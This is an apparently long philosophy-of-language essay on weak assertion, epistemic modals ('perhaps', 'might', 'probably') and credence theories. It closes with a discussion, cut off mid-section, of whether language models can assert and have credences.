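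The logic concerns what a speaker is committed to. Nobody draws every consequence of what they say, so a speaker who asserts "if p, then q" and "p" may never have thought about q. But once someone points q out, the speaker has to accept it or take something back. In the rules below, the arrow marks this kind of commitment, $\neg$ means "not", $\Diamond$ means "might", and $\bot$ marks a combination of attitudes that is absurd:

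- Strongly asserting a claim commits the speaker to weakly asserting it: $+A \Rightarrow \oplus A$.
- Weakly asserting a claim is equivalent to weakly rejecting its negation: $\oplus A \Leftrightarrow \ominus\neg A$. Likewise, $\ominus A \Leftrightarrow \oplus\neg A$.
- "Perhaps A" licenses "It might be that A", and the reverse: $\oplus A \Leftrightarrow +\Diamond A$.
- Strongly asserting and weakly rejecting the same claim is absurd: $+A, \ominus A \Rightarrow \bot$.
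- If strongly asserting A would lead to absurdity, the speaker is already committed to weakly rejecting A. If weakly rejecting A would lead to absurdity, the speaker is already committed to strongly asserting it.
- If $+B$ follows from $+A$, then $\oplus A \Rightarrow \oplus B$, with a restriction.

Under the third rule, "perhaps" and "might" sentences have the same consequences, but they are different speech acts. "Perhaps it opened in 1874" is a weak assertion that it opened in 1874, while "It might have opened in 1874" is a strong assertion with "might" in its content. Incurvati and Schlöder take weak assertion as basic and use it to explain "might", much as bilateralists use "no" to explain "not". They call the result multilateralism and conjecture that "probably" could be explained in a similar way.

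The last rule covers ordinary reasoning from uncertain premises. For example, we can infer "perhaps the railway company paid for the bridge" from "if the bridge opened in 1874, the railway company paid for it" and "perhaps it opened in 1874". But weak assertions don't combine as freely as strong ones. We can't infer "perhaps it opened in both 1874 and 1847" from "perhaps it opened in 1874" and "perhaps it opened in 1847".

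The restriction is that the reasoning from $+A$ to $+B$ may use only strongly asserted premises and may not convert a "might" back into a "perhaps". Suppose a speaker says "Perhaps it opened in 1874" ($\oplus p$) and "It might not have" ($+\Diamond\neg p$). Assume $+p$. From $+\Diamond\neg p$ we get $\oplus\neg p$ and then $\ominus p$, which contradicts $+p$. Without the restriction, this absurdity would extend to the weak assertion $\oplus p$, and the speaker's two statements would be incoherent together.

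Incurvati and Schlöder (2022), in *Epistemic Multilateral Logic*, also give a reason based on evidence. To apply the rule, you consider a situation in which the bridge did open in 1874, and where there may be evidence you don't have now, such as a dated photograph. A rejection based only on your present lack of evidence may not be justified in that situation, so you can't use it as a premise.

### A contradiction and a near neighbour

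In 2007 Seth Yalcin pointed out a puzzle about "might". "It is raining and I don't know that it is raining", a version of Moore's paradox, sounds wrong as an assertion but fine after "suppose". A norm on asserting would explain this, since someone who only supposes a thing needn't know it. But "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds wrong even after "suppose", so a norm on asserting can't be the whole explanation.

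In the multilateral logic, the sentence is absurd because of what "might" means. For the bridge, with $\wedge$ for "and", the derivation runs:

1. $+(p \wedge \Diamond\neg p)$: the speaker asserts that it opened in 1874 and might not have.
2. $+p$: from step 1, the speaker is committed to asserting that it opened in 1874.
3. $+\Diamond\neg p$: also from step 1, the speaker is committed to asserting that it might not have.
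4. $\oplus\neg p$: from step 3, by the rule that links "might" and "perhaps".
5. $\ominus p$: from step 4, because weakly asserting a negation is equivalent to weakly rejecting the claim.
6. $\bot$: from steps 2 and 5, because the speaker both asserts and rejects p.

To explain why "p and it might not be that p" is still bad after "suppose", the 2022 paper adds a sign for supposing, which it describes as proposing to add a claim to the common ground temporarily. Whatever would follow from asserting a claim also follows from supposing it, so supposing this sentence is absurd too. People sometimes suppose a contradiction without noticing because it takes a long argument to find, but this one is obvious to anyone who understands "and", "not" and "might".

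"Perhaps it opened in 1874, perhaps it didn't" looks similar but is consistent. By the rules for negation, the speaker weakly rejects both p and not-p. Neither claim can then enter the common ground, but there is no clash, because a clash requires a strong assertion and the speaker hasn't made one. If the speaker then said "It did", there would be a clash.

Incurvati and Schlöder give a general proof that there is no contradiction, which checking a few steps can't establish. They translate their logic into S5, a standard logic of necessity and possibility. Strong assertion becomes "true in every possible world", weak assertion "true in at least one" and weak rejection "false in at least one". A model with two worlds is enough here, one where the bridge opened in 1874 and one where it opened in 1847. p is true in one world and false in the other, as the two weak assertions require. By contrast,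 asserting "p and it might not be that p" would require p to be true in every world and false in at least one.

### The price of the solution

If "not p, but it might be that p" is absurd, classical reasoning seems to prove that everything that might be so is so. Given that it might be that p, adding not-p produces an absurdity, so p follows by reductio ad absurdum. Jeffrey Russell and John Hawthorne argued in 2016 that a plausible theory of "might" can avoid a result like this only if the order in which people accept claims makes a difference. Incurvati and Schlöder avoid it by restricting reductio in the same way as the rule about entailment. An absurdity that depends on converting "might" into "perhaps" shows that the speaker can't assert not-p, but it doesn't show that not-p is false.

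They say that their logic retains classical logic, which is true in the sense that every classically valid argument remains valid when its premises and conclusion are strong assertions. But reductio and conditional proof (proving "if A, then B" by assuming A and deriving B) no longer always work.

Some related sentences sound just as bad but are not absurd in this logic. Matthew Mandelkern pointed out examples of the form "It might be that p and it might not be that p", where the first "might" applies to everything after it. Adding a rule that makes all such sentences absurd would make "might p" entail p again. Incurvati and Schlöder instead argue that someone who says "It might be that A" presupposes that one can suppose A, and nobody can coherently suppose "p and it might not be that p". This is plausible, but it explains the complicated cases by pragmatics and the simple one by logic,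 and a sceptic could reasonably ask for a single explanation of both.

Another objection concerns the logic's rule that flatly asserting that something won't happen commits the speaker to denying that it might. Justin Bledin and Tamar Lando use the 1980 American election as an example. Polls put Ronald Reagan far ahead of Jimmy Carter, so a voter could justifiably believe that Carter would not win, but it would have been rash to believe that he had no chance. Incurvati and Schlöder reply that their logic preserves commitment but doesn't always preserve evidence. A speaker who says flatly that Carter won't win must, if someone asks whether he might, deny it or take the statement back.

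On this point Incurvati and Schlöder's theory fits poorly with Mandelkern and Dorst's view that assertion is weak. Liam, who says without hedging that John will bring Indian food, would probably admit that John might bring Chinese. Incurvati and Schlöder have to say that he has then withdrawn his assertion, whereas Mandelkern and Dorst could say that he stands by it.

### Geach's and Swanson's objections

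Expressivists explain a word's meaning by the attitude that speakers express with it. The standard objection, the Frege–Geach problem, is that such words also occur where nobody is expressing the attitude, as in "if" clauses. An example is the argument "If the bridge might have opened in 1874, it might have carried trains. It might have opened in 1874. So it might have carried trains." If "might" in the second premise only expressed an attitude, that premise wouldn't match the "if" clause of the first, and the argument would no longer be modus ponens.

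Incurvati and Schlöder avoid this by treating "might" as part of the content in both places. But the problem returns if the second sentence is "Perhaps it opened in 1874", where they don't treat "perhaps" as part of the content. They validate the argument in three steps. From the weak assertion we can infer the strong assertion "It might have opened in 1874". Modus ponens then gives "It might have carried trains", and from that we can infer "Perhaps it carried trains".

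Critics' deeper complaint is that expressivists assume that assenting to a claim and dissenting from it are incompatible, without explaining why. Incurvati and Schlöder accept that they take this as basic, but answer that everyone else takes something similar as basic, usually the incompatibility of truth and falsity. This reply puts their view on a par with its rivals on this point, but gives no reason to prefer it.

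Eric Swanson objected in 2010 that "might" can occur within the scope of words such as "every", which would be a mystery if "might" merely expressed an attitude. In "Every day it might be raining", each day has its own possibility of rain, and a speaker can't express a separate attitude for each day with a single word. Incurvati and Schlöder accept this argument about "might" but reply that "perhaps" behaves differently, since "Every day perhaps it is raining" is not acceptable English.

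The facts about "every" and "might" are in dispute. Gagnon and Wellwood (2010) describe a principle, proposed by Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, that phrases such as "every girl" can't take scope over a "might" that concerns what is known. Suppose there are five girls in a room, and we know that two kissed John and two didn't, but not which ones. "Every girl might have kissed John" could mean that each girl individually may have kissed him, which is true, or that it's possible that all five did, which is false. Under the principle, the sentence has only the false reading. Arregui agrees with Swanson about which scopes are possible in general, but notes that he didn't discuss von Fintel and Iatridou's examples. If the principle is right, Incurvati and Schlöder lose one of their contrasts between "might" and "perhaps" but keep the one about "if" clauses.

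### Can anyone suppose an assertion?

Kürbis (2023), in *Supposition*, raises a more basic objection to the bilateral logics of Smiley and Rumfitt. Supposing is a speech act. Someone who says "Suppose it opened in 1874" neither asserts that it did nor asks whether it did. One speech act can't occur inside another, which is why "Suppose was the accused in Berlin? Yes" is gibberish. But every formula in a bilateral proof carries a sign for assertion or rejection, and many of the proofs assume such a formula and later discharge it, so that the conclusion no longer depends on it. Kürbis concludes that bilateral logic requires people to suppose assertions, which nobody can do. He doesn't discuss weak assertion, but his objection applies there too, because the rules about absurdity and entailment also start from signed assumptions.

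Supposing that A is assertible, an obvious repair, is different from supposing A. Kürbis shows this with an example from Michael Dummett in which everyone who enters a certain room dies before nightfall. You are all set to go in, so it is assertible that you will, but you change your mind and survive. "If you go into that room, you will die before nightfall" is true, but "If it is assertible that you will go into that room, you will die before nightfall" is false.

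Kürbis also rejects two other repairs. In 1997 the logician John Kearns added separate signs for supposing and treated conclusions drawn from suppositions as suppositions too. Kürbis objects that a supposition is where reasoning starts and can't be its result. The second repair reads a proof as a conditional assertion, much as "If you go to the shop, get some beers" is a conditional request. Kürbis objects that the request depends on your going to the shop, not on anybody's asserting that you will.

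In the 2022 paper, Incurvati and Schlöder had already distinguished supposing a claim, which gets its own sign, from introducing a hypothesis within a proof, but they left the details for later work. They also explain the rule about absurdity by what would happen if a speaker, given their existing commitments, asserted a claim. Kürbis grants that one can suppose that somebody asserts something, but says this differs from supposing the claim itself.

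Their logic distinguishes the two in at least one important case. Asserting that the bridge opened in 1874 commits the speaker to "It must have opened in 1874", but "If it opened in 1874, it must have" is not a theorem, because the restriction on converting "might" into "perhaps" blocks the derivation. A defender could therefore say that the signed assumptions are hypothetical assertions, and that the restriction marks where one may treat them as suppositions about the bridge. This defence looks promising, but it would need an argument for each rule that discharges an assumption.

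Kürbis himself thinks the signs in bilateral proofs are operators for truth and negation that can't occur inside other sentences, rather than signs for speech acts. Even if that is right, it concerns only the proof system. The observations about "perhaps" in questions, commands and "if" clauses don't depend on that system, and neither does the claim that a speaker can use the word to keep a denial out of the common ground.

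## Is weak assertion the same act as reporting a credence?

A sceptic could accept all of Incurvati and Schlöder's observations about "perhaps" and still doubt that it marks a separate speech act. People usually keep a denial out of the common ground because they think the denial may be mistaken, so "Perhaps it opened in 1874" might just let others know that the speaker's credence in 1874 isn't negligible. Whether weak assertion can be reduced to reporting a credence in this way depends on what "letting others know" means, because speakers do several different things with probability words.

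### Reports, expressions and chances

"I am 60% confident it opened in 1874" reports a credence. "There's a 60% chance that it opened in 1874" seems to be about something other than the speaker, but it isn't obvious what.

Swanson, in *Probability in Philosophy of Language*, gives an example in which the stated probability can't be a physical chance. Bob bought four of the hundred tickets in a fair raffle, and the winner has already been picked by a deterministic method. Someone who knows all this but hasn't heard the result may say "There's a 4% chance that Bob won." They know that the objective chance is either 0 or 1, so they can't be claiming that it is 4%. Swanson suggests that they are giving something like an estimate of the truth value of "Bob won", and arguably not describing the world at all. The bridge's opening is also in the past, and someone who gives 1874 a 60% chance doesn't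 think the year is still undecided.

Speakers can also talk about what the evidence supports. "The surviving records make 1874 probable" is a claim about the records. It could be true even if nobody had read them, and a speaker who distrusted them could say it while thinking 1847 more likely.

Expressing a credence is different from reporting one. Someone who says "I am in pain" reports a pain, while someone who says "Ouch!" expresses one. Many philosophers think that "I am fairly confident it opened in 1874" and "It probably opened in 1874" differ in a similar way. Moss (2015) gives an example that supports this view in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*. Liem's father, Eric, has noted the colour of Liem's shirt on 800 consecutive days, and it was green on 500 of them. Liem's friend Madeleine has done the same for 8 days, and it was green on 5. Neither has seen him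 today, and both have a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green. But Eric can say "Liem is definitely likely to be wearing green", while Madeleine would do better to say "It might be probable that Liem is wearing green."

Eric can say "It is almost certainly the case that Liem is probably wearing green", but Madeleine can't. Neither paraphrase of "probably" fits this difference. If the word stated an objective chance, Eric couldn't say the sentence, because he knows that the chance is 0 or 1 by now and is far from certain that it is 1. If it reported the speaker's own probability, Madeleine could say the sentence, because she knows what her eight days of evidence support.

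(The ten samples of the bridge's date have a similar limitation, with a twist. A thousand samples would pin down how often the model answers "1874" much more precisely, but they wouldn't add any evidence about the bridge. Eric's extra days are evidence about Liem.)

Moss also cites a remark by Jonathan Bennett about conditionals that also applies to weak assertion. A speaker who says "If it rained, the match was off" wants to convince the hearer of a high probability, and it doesn't matter that the probability is the speaker's own. Seth Yalcin similarly notes that the reasons people give for "It might be raining" are about the weather. A speaker asked why it is probable that the bridge opened in 1874 would mention the railway history, not their own state of mind.

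### Sentences that constrain credences

If "It probably opened in 1874" doesn't describe the speaker or a chance, it is unclear what accepting it involves. On the traditional view, accepting a sentence means accepting that the actual world is among the worlds where the sentence is true. Swanson's theory, constraint semantics, replaces sets of worlds with constraints on a person's credences. "It probably opened in 1874" expresses the constraint that one's credence in an 1874 opening be above 0.5. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 both satisfy it. A hearer who accepts the sentence adjusts their credences to satisfy the constraint, and doesn't need to learn anything about the speaker's mind.

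Moss works this out with probability measures, where a measure is a complete assignment of probabilities. The meaning of a sentence is a set of measures. In simple cases, with $p$ for "it opened in 1874", these are:

- "It opened in 1874": $\{m : m(p) = 1\}$
- "There is a 60% probability that it opened in 1874": $\{m : m(p) = 0.6\}$
- "It probably opened in 1874": $\{m : m(p) > 0.5\}$
- "It might have opened in 1874": $\{m : m(p) > 0\}$

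*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* describes the option of treating "the probability that p is 0.6" as having the simple content p, with a degree of belief of 0.6 attached. Moss instead builds the number into the content. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, traces her choice to the truism that people can say what they believe. If people often believe probabilistic contents, they should be able to assert them too.

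Moss's theory gives good results when one probability word governs another. Suppose an archivist is 60% confident that the ironwork for the bridge arrived in 1873, in which case there is a 70% chance that the bridge opened in 1874. Otherwise the ironwork arrived in 1880, and the bridge can't have opened in 1874. The archivist's credence that it opened in 1874 is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so they can't say "It probably opened in 1874." But they can say "It is probably the case that 1874 is likely." Moss's rule for such sentences takes a background question, here when the ironwork arrived, and adds up the probabilities of the answers that would make 1874 likely. Only the 1873 answer does, so the total is 0.6, which is above 0.5.

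The calculation has to be roundabout because a probability measure assigns probabilities to sets of worlds, and for Moss the meaning of "1874 is likely" is a set of measures. *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals* (2022) notes that her measures aren't defined on sets of measures, so "probably" can't simply assign that meaning a probability.

Treating such claims as ordinary propositions also leads to trouble, as Charlow (2018) proves for "might" in *Grading Modal Judgment*. Suppose that "might p" is true when a person's information leaves p open, and that their information always determines whether it does. A coherent person gives credence 1 to whatever their information entails, so their credence in "might p" is 1 if the information leaves p open and 0 if it doesn't. They can never be 70% confident that p might be so, yet people do seem to have that kind of partial confidence. Charlow accepts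 that Moss's theory allows for it, but objects that the theory does so by giving the person a high credence in a substitute claim (such as one about ironwork), when they seem to have a degree of belief in the "might" claim itself.

Moss and Incurvati and Schlöder explain uncertain talk differently. For Moss, a speaker who says "It probably opened in 1874" makes an ordinary assertion, but its content is probabilistic. Incurvati and Schlöder place the difference in the speech act, so that someone who says "Perhaps it opened in 1874" weakly asserts the ordinary proposition that it opened in 1874.

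### Toulmin's guarded assertion

The second approach is older than the logic of weak assertion. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that "It will probably rain this evening" has the same content as "It will rain this evening", and that "probably" changes the force, making the assertion guarded. Similarly, someone who says "I will probably come to the party" avoids promising to come.

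On Toulmin's view, as Botting (2018) sets it out, a speaker who says "It will probably rain this evening" isn't reporting their own confidence, though they should be fairly confident of rain and hearers may infer that they are. The speaker should also have evidence that makes rain likely, but they aren't talking about that evidence. Having it is a condition for using "probably", much as having a licence is a condition for driving. Toulmin relies mainly on how people contradict such a forecast. They say "It will not rain this evening", exactly as they would if the forecaster had left out "probably". If the forecast were about a probability, they would contradict it by saying "It will probably not rain" or "The probability of rain is low."

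But both replies are good English. As in Benton and van Elswyk's test, some critics dispute the claim itself and others dispute its probability. So Toulmin's evidence shows that people can use "probably" to guard an assertion, but not that this is all the word means.

John Searle's deeper objection is that if "probably" meant that the speaker is guardedly asserting something, every occurrence of the word should carry a guarded assertion. But "In 1870 the scheme was probably going to fail" doesn't imply that anyone made a guarded prediction in 1870. Searle used the name "speech act fallacy" for the mistake of confusing what a word means with what people do by saying it. Botting thinks the objection succeeds. He holds that Toulmin's account correctly describes one use of "probably", but that the word itself always refers to a probability.

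Searle's objection is less of a problem for Incurvati and Schlöder than it was for Toulmin. They claim that "perhaps" does not readily occur in the grammatical positions that cause trouble for Toulmin's account, and where "might" occurs in those positions, they treat it as part of the content.

A speaker can also guard an assertion without having a middling credence. Botting describes speakers who are certain of their premises and that the premises entail the conclusion, but who still qualify what they say because a mistake would have serious consequences. An engineer could be just as sure of a calculation at a public inquiry as in a classroom, but say "probably" only at the inquiry. A theory that infers the speaker's credence directly from the word would imply that the engineer was less confident at the inquiry. The engineer might be slightly less confident there, since high stakes make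 people double-check, but needn't be.

### Four tests

Suppose that the bridge turns out to have opened in 1847. Four tests then bring out how the sentences differ:

| Sentence | What "That's false" denies | After the discovery | Adding "but it didn't" | In an "if" clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874." | That the speaker is 60% confident | The report may still have been true | Odd to say, but both parts can be true | Fine |
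| "The surviving records make 1874 probable." | That those records do so | The claim may still be true | Fine | Fine |
| "It probably opened in 1874." | That 1874 is probable | The speaker has to give it up | Contradictory | Restricted |
| "Perhaps it opened in 1874." | The date, if the reply makes sense at all | The speaker has to give it up | Contradictory | Odd |

The first test is the least clear-cut. Moss imagines someone who has just seen Liem in a red shirt and overhears Eric say that Liem is almost certainly probably wearing green. It would be pedantic but acceptable for the eavesdropper to reply that this is false, not almost certain, since Liem is wearing red. The reply raises the same dilemma as Bob's remark about the keys, since Eric can't have been describing either his own evidence or a body of evidence that included the eavesdropper's. In reply to a sentence with "perhaps",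 "No, it was 1847" is much more natural than "That's false", as one would expect if the speaker hadn't made a claim that could be false.

The discovery that the bridge didn't open in 1874 is more revealing. A speaker who reported 60% confidence that it did may rightly insist that they really were 60% confident. A speaker who said "perhaps" has to stop keeping "It didn't open in 1874" out of the common ground, but they don't have to admit to a false statement about the bridge, because they never made one. The two facts together are hard to explain if "perhaps" reports a credence, but not if it expresses a stance on what the conversation may accept, since a speaker can drop a stance without having been wrong about anything.

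The third test gives a clearer contrast after "suppose". "Suppose I am 60% confident that it opened in 1874 and it didn't" describes an everyday mistake, but "Suppose it probably opened in 1874 and it didn't" is hard to make sense of. Incurvati and Schlöder rely on this difference in answering a referee, who had pointed out that "Suppose I assent to p and dissent from p" sounds better than "Suppose p and it might not be that p." They reply that the first sentence only reports an incoherent pair of attitudes, while the second in effect expresses them. People can be incoherent, so it isn't absurd to suppose that someone is.

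On these three tests, "perhaps" behaves like "probably" and unlike a credence report. So anyone who wants to explain weak assertion in terms of credence would do much better to say that it expresses a credence than that it reports one.

The evidence from embedding is harder to interpret. "Perhaps" sounds wrong in "if" clauses, but linguists have found real examples of other epistemic words there. "Probably" also combines with other such words, as when George Washington wrote in 1776 that the time was near "which must probably determine" whether Americans would be free. Moss argues that these combinations carry information. Eric, who says "definitely likely", and Madeleine, who says "might be probable", have the same credence but very different amounts of evidence, and Eric's credence would change much less if Liem wore blue for a week.

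The logic of weak assertion doesn't allow such differences for "might", since "perhaps it might be raining" has the same consequences as "perhaps it is raining". Incurvati and Schlöder discuss one exception, adapted from Keith DeRose. John has taken a medical test. A negative result would rule out a disease, and a positive one would leave it open. Before the results arrive, his partner Jane says that it might be the case that he might have it, and that the results will tell them. On their analysis, Jane's second "might" is about the common ground as it will be once the results are in. This explanation fits Jane, who is waiting for a particular piece of news, but not Madeleine, who isn't waiting for any news and has simply seen very few shirts.

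### Weak assertion as a credence threshold

The reduction may still work if assent is a matter of credence. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) uses a model in which speakers may flatly assert a claim when its probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is below 1 because people sometimes assert things that are very likely but not certain. Suppose that assenting to a claim means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it. Weakly asserting p excludes assent to not-p, so "perhaps p" requires a credence in not-p below 0.9, and so a credence in p above 0.1.

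This seems to work for the bridge example. With credences of 0.6 in 1874, 0.3 in 1847 and 0.1 in 1784, the speaker can't flatly assert any of the dates, but they can say "perhaps" of 1874 and 1847. They can deny 1784 outright, because their credence that the bridge didn't open then is 0.9. Several rules of the logic also hold, such as the rule that anyone who may assert p may also say "perhaps p".

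But the rule for "and" fails. Suppose the speaker has a credence of 0.92 that the bridge opened in 1874 and the same credence in an unrelated claim, that the town hall burned down in 1901. They may assert each. If the two claims are independent, the credence in both together is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so the speaker may not assert the conjunction. They may even weakly reject it. They could then say "It opened in 1874", "The town hall burned down in 1901" and "Perhaps not both", which is absurd both in the logic and in ordinary English. With nine such claims, the credence that all are true is about 0.47, so the speaker should think it more likely than not that at least one is false.

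A higher threshold wouldn't help if it were still below 1. If two independent claims each have a credence equal to the threshold t, their conjunction has credence t², which is lower than t.

The second failure concerns the inference from "if p, then q" and "perhaps p" to "perhaps q". Let p be that the bridge opened in 1874 and q that the railway company paid for it, and suppose the speaker's credences are:

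| | The company paid | The company didn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1874 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Opened in another year | 0 | 0.85 |

On the material-conditional reading, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Its probability is therefore 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, so the speaker may assert it. Their credence in not-p is 0.85, which is below 0.9, so they may also say "Perhaps it opened in 1874." But their credence in not-q is 0.95, so they can't say "Perhaps the company paid" and may flatly assert that it didn't.

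A reductionist can object to the way this example treats the conditional. Hardly anyone with these credences would say "If it opened in 1874, the company paid", because among the cases where it did open in 1874, the company paid in only one out of three. As Swanson explains, Ernest Adams held that the probability of an "if" sentence is the conditional probability of the second part given the first, here 0.05 / 0.15 = 1/3. David Lewis defended the material conditional at one time but got the same number for its assertibility. He started from the probability of the material conditional and subtracted a penalty for the risk that it is true merely because p is false:

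$$0.90 - 0.85 \times \frac{0.10}{0.15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

On either account, the speaker shouldn't have asserted the conditional, and the counterexample collapses.

A smaller one remains. Let the credence in p-and-q be 0.099, in p-and-not-q 0.011, and in neither 0.89. The conditional probability of q given p is now exactly 0.9, so the speaker may assert the conditional even by Adams's standard. The credence in not-p is 0.89, so "perhaps p" passes, but the credence in not-q is 0.901, so "perhaps q" fails. This can happen because q can be less probable than p even when it is very likely given p, so "perhaps p" can narrowly pass when "perhaps q" does not.

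Adams's standard is also hard to combine with the view that conditionals are ordinary propositions, because Lewis proved that the probability of an ordinary proposition can't in general equal the matching conditional probability. In outline, his proof splits the probability of "if p, then q" into the cases where q is true and the cases where it is false. The conditional probability of q given p is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the probability of the conditional equals the probability of q alone. In the first table, that would mean that 1/3 equals 0.05. Adams concluded that conditionals are sometimes neither true nor false. The arrow in the multilateral logic, by contrast, obeys the classical axioms for the material conditional, and Incurvati and Schlöder say that not every English "if" corresponds to it. The large counterexample is therefore a fair test of whether thresholds reproduce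 their logic, but weak evidence about how people reason with "if".

If the threshold is exactly 1, all these failures disappear. A speaker who is certain of p and certain of q is also certain of "p and q". If the speaker is certain of "if p, then q", then q is at least as probable as p, so if the credence in p is above 0, the credence in q is too. With finitely many possibilities, "assert" means "true in every possibility the speaker gives a credence above 0", and "perhaps" means "true in at least one of them". This closely resembles the translation into S5 that Incurvati and Schlöder used to prove their logic consistent.

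"Perhaps" then fits every credence above 0. A speaker could use it for 1874 at 0.6, for 1847 at 0.3, or for another year at one in a million, so someone who hears "Perhaps 1874, perhaps 1847" learns nothing about which is more likely. People could also almost never assert anything flatly, since few are ever completely certain. Liam couldn't say that John will bring Indian food, and many speakers who had just read it on the order couldn't say so either.

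On this version, a weak assertion of p doesn't imply that the speaker leans toward p. This is less of an objection than it may seem, because on Incurvati and Schlöder's theory too, a weak assertion of p excludes assent to not-p "and nothing more". But the reductionist can no longer treat "perhaps" as a vague percentage.

### What a reductionist can still say

One reply is to keep the threshold below 1 and give up the rule that someone who believes two claims must also believe their conjunction. The resulting notion of belief is still coherent. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) treats belief as probability above a threshold and gives models in which a person's beliefs are simply a collection of claims. It proves that any probability model, with any fractional threshold between 0 and 1, has a matching model of this kind. People also seem to reason this way in some cases. In an example Botting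 takes from the paradox of the preface, an author may believe every sentence in a book and still say "Probably, it is not the case that everything I have written in this book is true".

Incurvati and Schlöder answer this well by distinguishing evidence from commitment. An author's evidence may well support each sentence in a text but not all of them together. A critic can still hold the author to all of them by going through them one at a time and asking which one the author takes back. A threshold could determine when a speaker has enough evidence to say "perhaps", while the logic determines what the speaker is answerable to others for after saying it. A correct account of the threshold therefore wouldn't by itself explain what the act is.

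A more promising reply keeps the threshold at 1 but applies it only to the possibilities that the participants take seriously. Two people discussing a railway history don't usually consider that it might be a forgery. If they set that possibility aside, they can be certain of what the book supports, so they can assert it. "Perhaps it opened in 1874" would then mean that 1874 has some credence among the possibilities they take seriously. This preserves the logic and removes the impossible demand for certainty. But the participants largely decide which possibilities to take seriously, and they do so partly by saying "perhaps", so a reductionist who gives this reply accepts a good part of the theory of weak assertion.

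The best reply, I would suggest to any reductionist, gives up the report altogether.

On this version, "Perhaps it opened in 1874" expresses the constraint of giving 1874 some credence, and the common ground is a set of credence functions that the participants jointly accept. Adding the constraint removes every function that gives 1874 no credence. While the constraint stays in force, "It didn't open in 1874" can't become common ground. The reductionist has then reproduced the essential effect of weak assertion, and the first three tests no longer count against the view, since they counted only against treating weak assertions as reports.

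Treating weak assertion as a credence report also makes it easy to explain how hearers learn about a speaker's confidence. *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021) gives an example in which Logan wonders whether Shiv is confident that a restaurant is close or only thinks that it may be. At first he considers the two equally likely. If Shiv were confident, she would almost certainly have said "The restaurant is close." She says instead that it might be close, so Logan becomes nearly certain that she isn't confident. But both sides can use this explanation, because Logan learns about Shiv's confidence from her choice of words, whether "might" expresses a credence or only keeps a possibility open.

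To separate the two views, we would need a speaker who keeps a possibility open without having any credence in it. A defence lawyer who is privately certain of a client's guilt may tell the jury "Perhaps he was in Berlin." If the jurors go along with this, they can't treat it as agreed that he wasn't there. The lawyer has then achieved the effect of a weak assertion with a credence of 0. But a reductionist can call the remark an insincere expression of credence, just as a lie is an insincere expression of belief, and lies often change the common ground too. The example shows that the effect doesn't depend on the speaker's actual credence, but it leaves open whether weak assertion is by nature the expression of a credence.

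### "Probably" and the missing degrees

Incurvati and Schlöder conjecture that "probably" modifies the force of an utterance, as "perhaps" does. If they are right, one could explain "likely" in terms of "probably", which would revive Toulmin's view and give it a logic. The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that things can be slightly likely, very likely or 60% likely, and their logic has no degrees. They suggest adding a theory of probability based on rules of inference, but leave this to future work.

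The new act would have to behave differently from both strong and weak assertion. "Perhaps it did, perhaps it didn't" is consistent, but "It probably did and it probably didn't" is not, so "probably" has to exclude more than "perhaps" does. Yet the new act can't obey strong assertion's rule for "and", because two independent claims that each have a probability of 0.6 are both probable, while their conjunction has a probability of only 0.36. And a denial is either in the common ground or out of it, so keeping one out "to degree 0.6" makes no obvious sense. Moss avoids this difficulty by including probabilities in the content of what is asserted.

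There is a strong case that "perhaps" does not report a credence. The case that it does not express one either is much weaker, and rests mainly on the embedding data and on the possibility of keeping a claim open for the sake of the conversation. For "probably" and percentages, the view that they express a credence is much stronger than the alternative, because nobody has yet worked the alternative out.

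Replacing "Perhaps it opened in 1874" with "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874" therefore changes more than the precision. The user learns that the speaker leans towards 1874, but the sentence is now about the speaker and no longer keeps the claim that it didn't open in 1874 out of the common ground. A speaker can express the lean without these changes by saying "Perhaps 1874, perhaps 1847, and 1874 is about twice as likely."

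## Can a language model assert, and does it have credences?

"I am 60% confident it opened in 1874" is true only if the speaker has that degree of confidence, and it is a report only if the speaker can assert things. A person meets both conditions. Philosophers dispute whether a language model meets either, and answering one question wouldn't answer the other. For example, a dog may be fairly confident that its owner is at the door, but it can't assert this.

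### What it takes to assert

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) collects several reasons to think that chatbots assert. People rely on chatbots largely because their output is informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to switch between speech acts: a false date is a fault in a factual answer, but not in a short story that the user asked for. And if a user challenges a date in a factual answer, a chatbot, unlike a talking clock, will usually give reasons for it, try not to contradict itself, and take it back if those reasons turn out to be bad.

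In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements that are harder to meet. The first is that a speaker's outputs have a descriptive function, which roughly means that they are supposed to be true or informative. A pre-trained model fails this requirement because it has only learned to predict text. If most web pages gave the wrong date for the bridge, a pre-trained model that repeated the error would be working properly. Developers usually then train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. If they reward answers that are correct or that agree with the sources supplied, the model's outputs may acquire a descriptive function.

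The second requirement is that the people a speaker deals with can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. Williams and Bayne explain that for Butlin and Viebahn this involves three conditions:

- hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is,
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do,
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's record. Some chatbots may also meet the second condition, since human judgements of their credibility shape them during fine-tuning. Butlin and Viebahn think that even these fail the third. They compare them to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. A loss of credibility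 would probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues, though less formally, that people who publicly assert something should stake some of their reputation on it.

But a dying witness with no reputation left to protect can still assert that the bridge opened in 1874, so the third condition can't mean that every loss of credibility must hurt the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn could require only that the speaker be the kind of being that such a loss can hurt. Their verdict on fine-tuned models would then depend on whether those models have interests, and there is no agreed test for that.

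### Speaking for someone else

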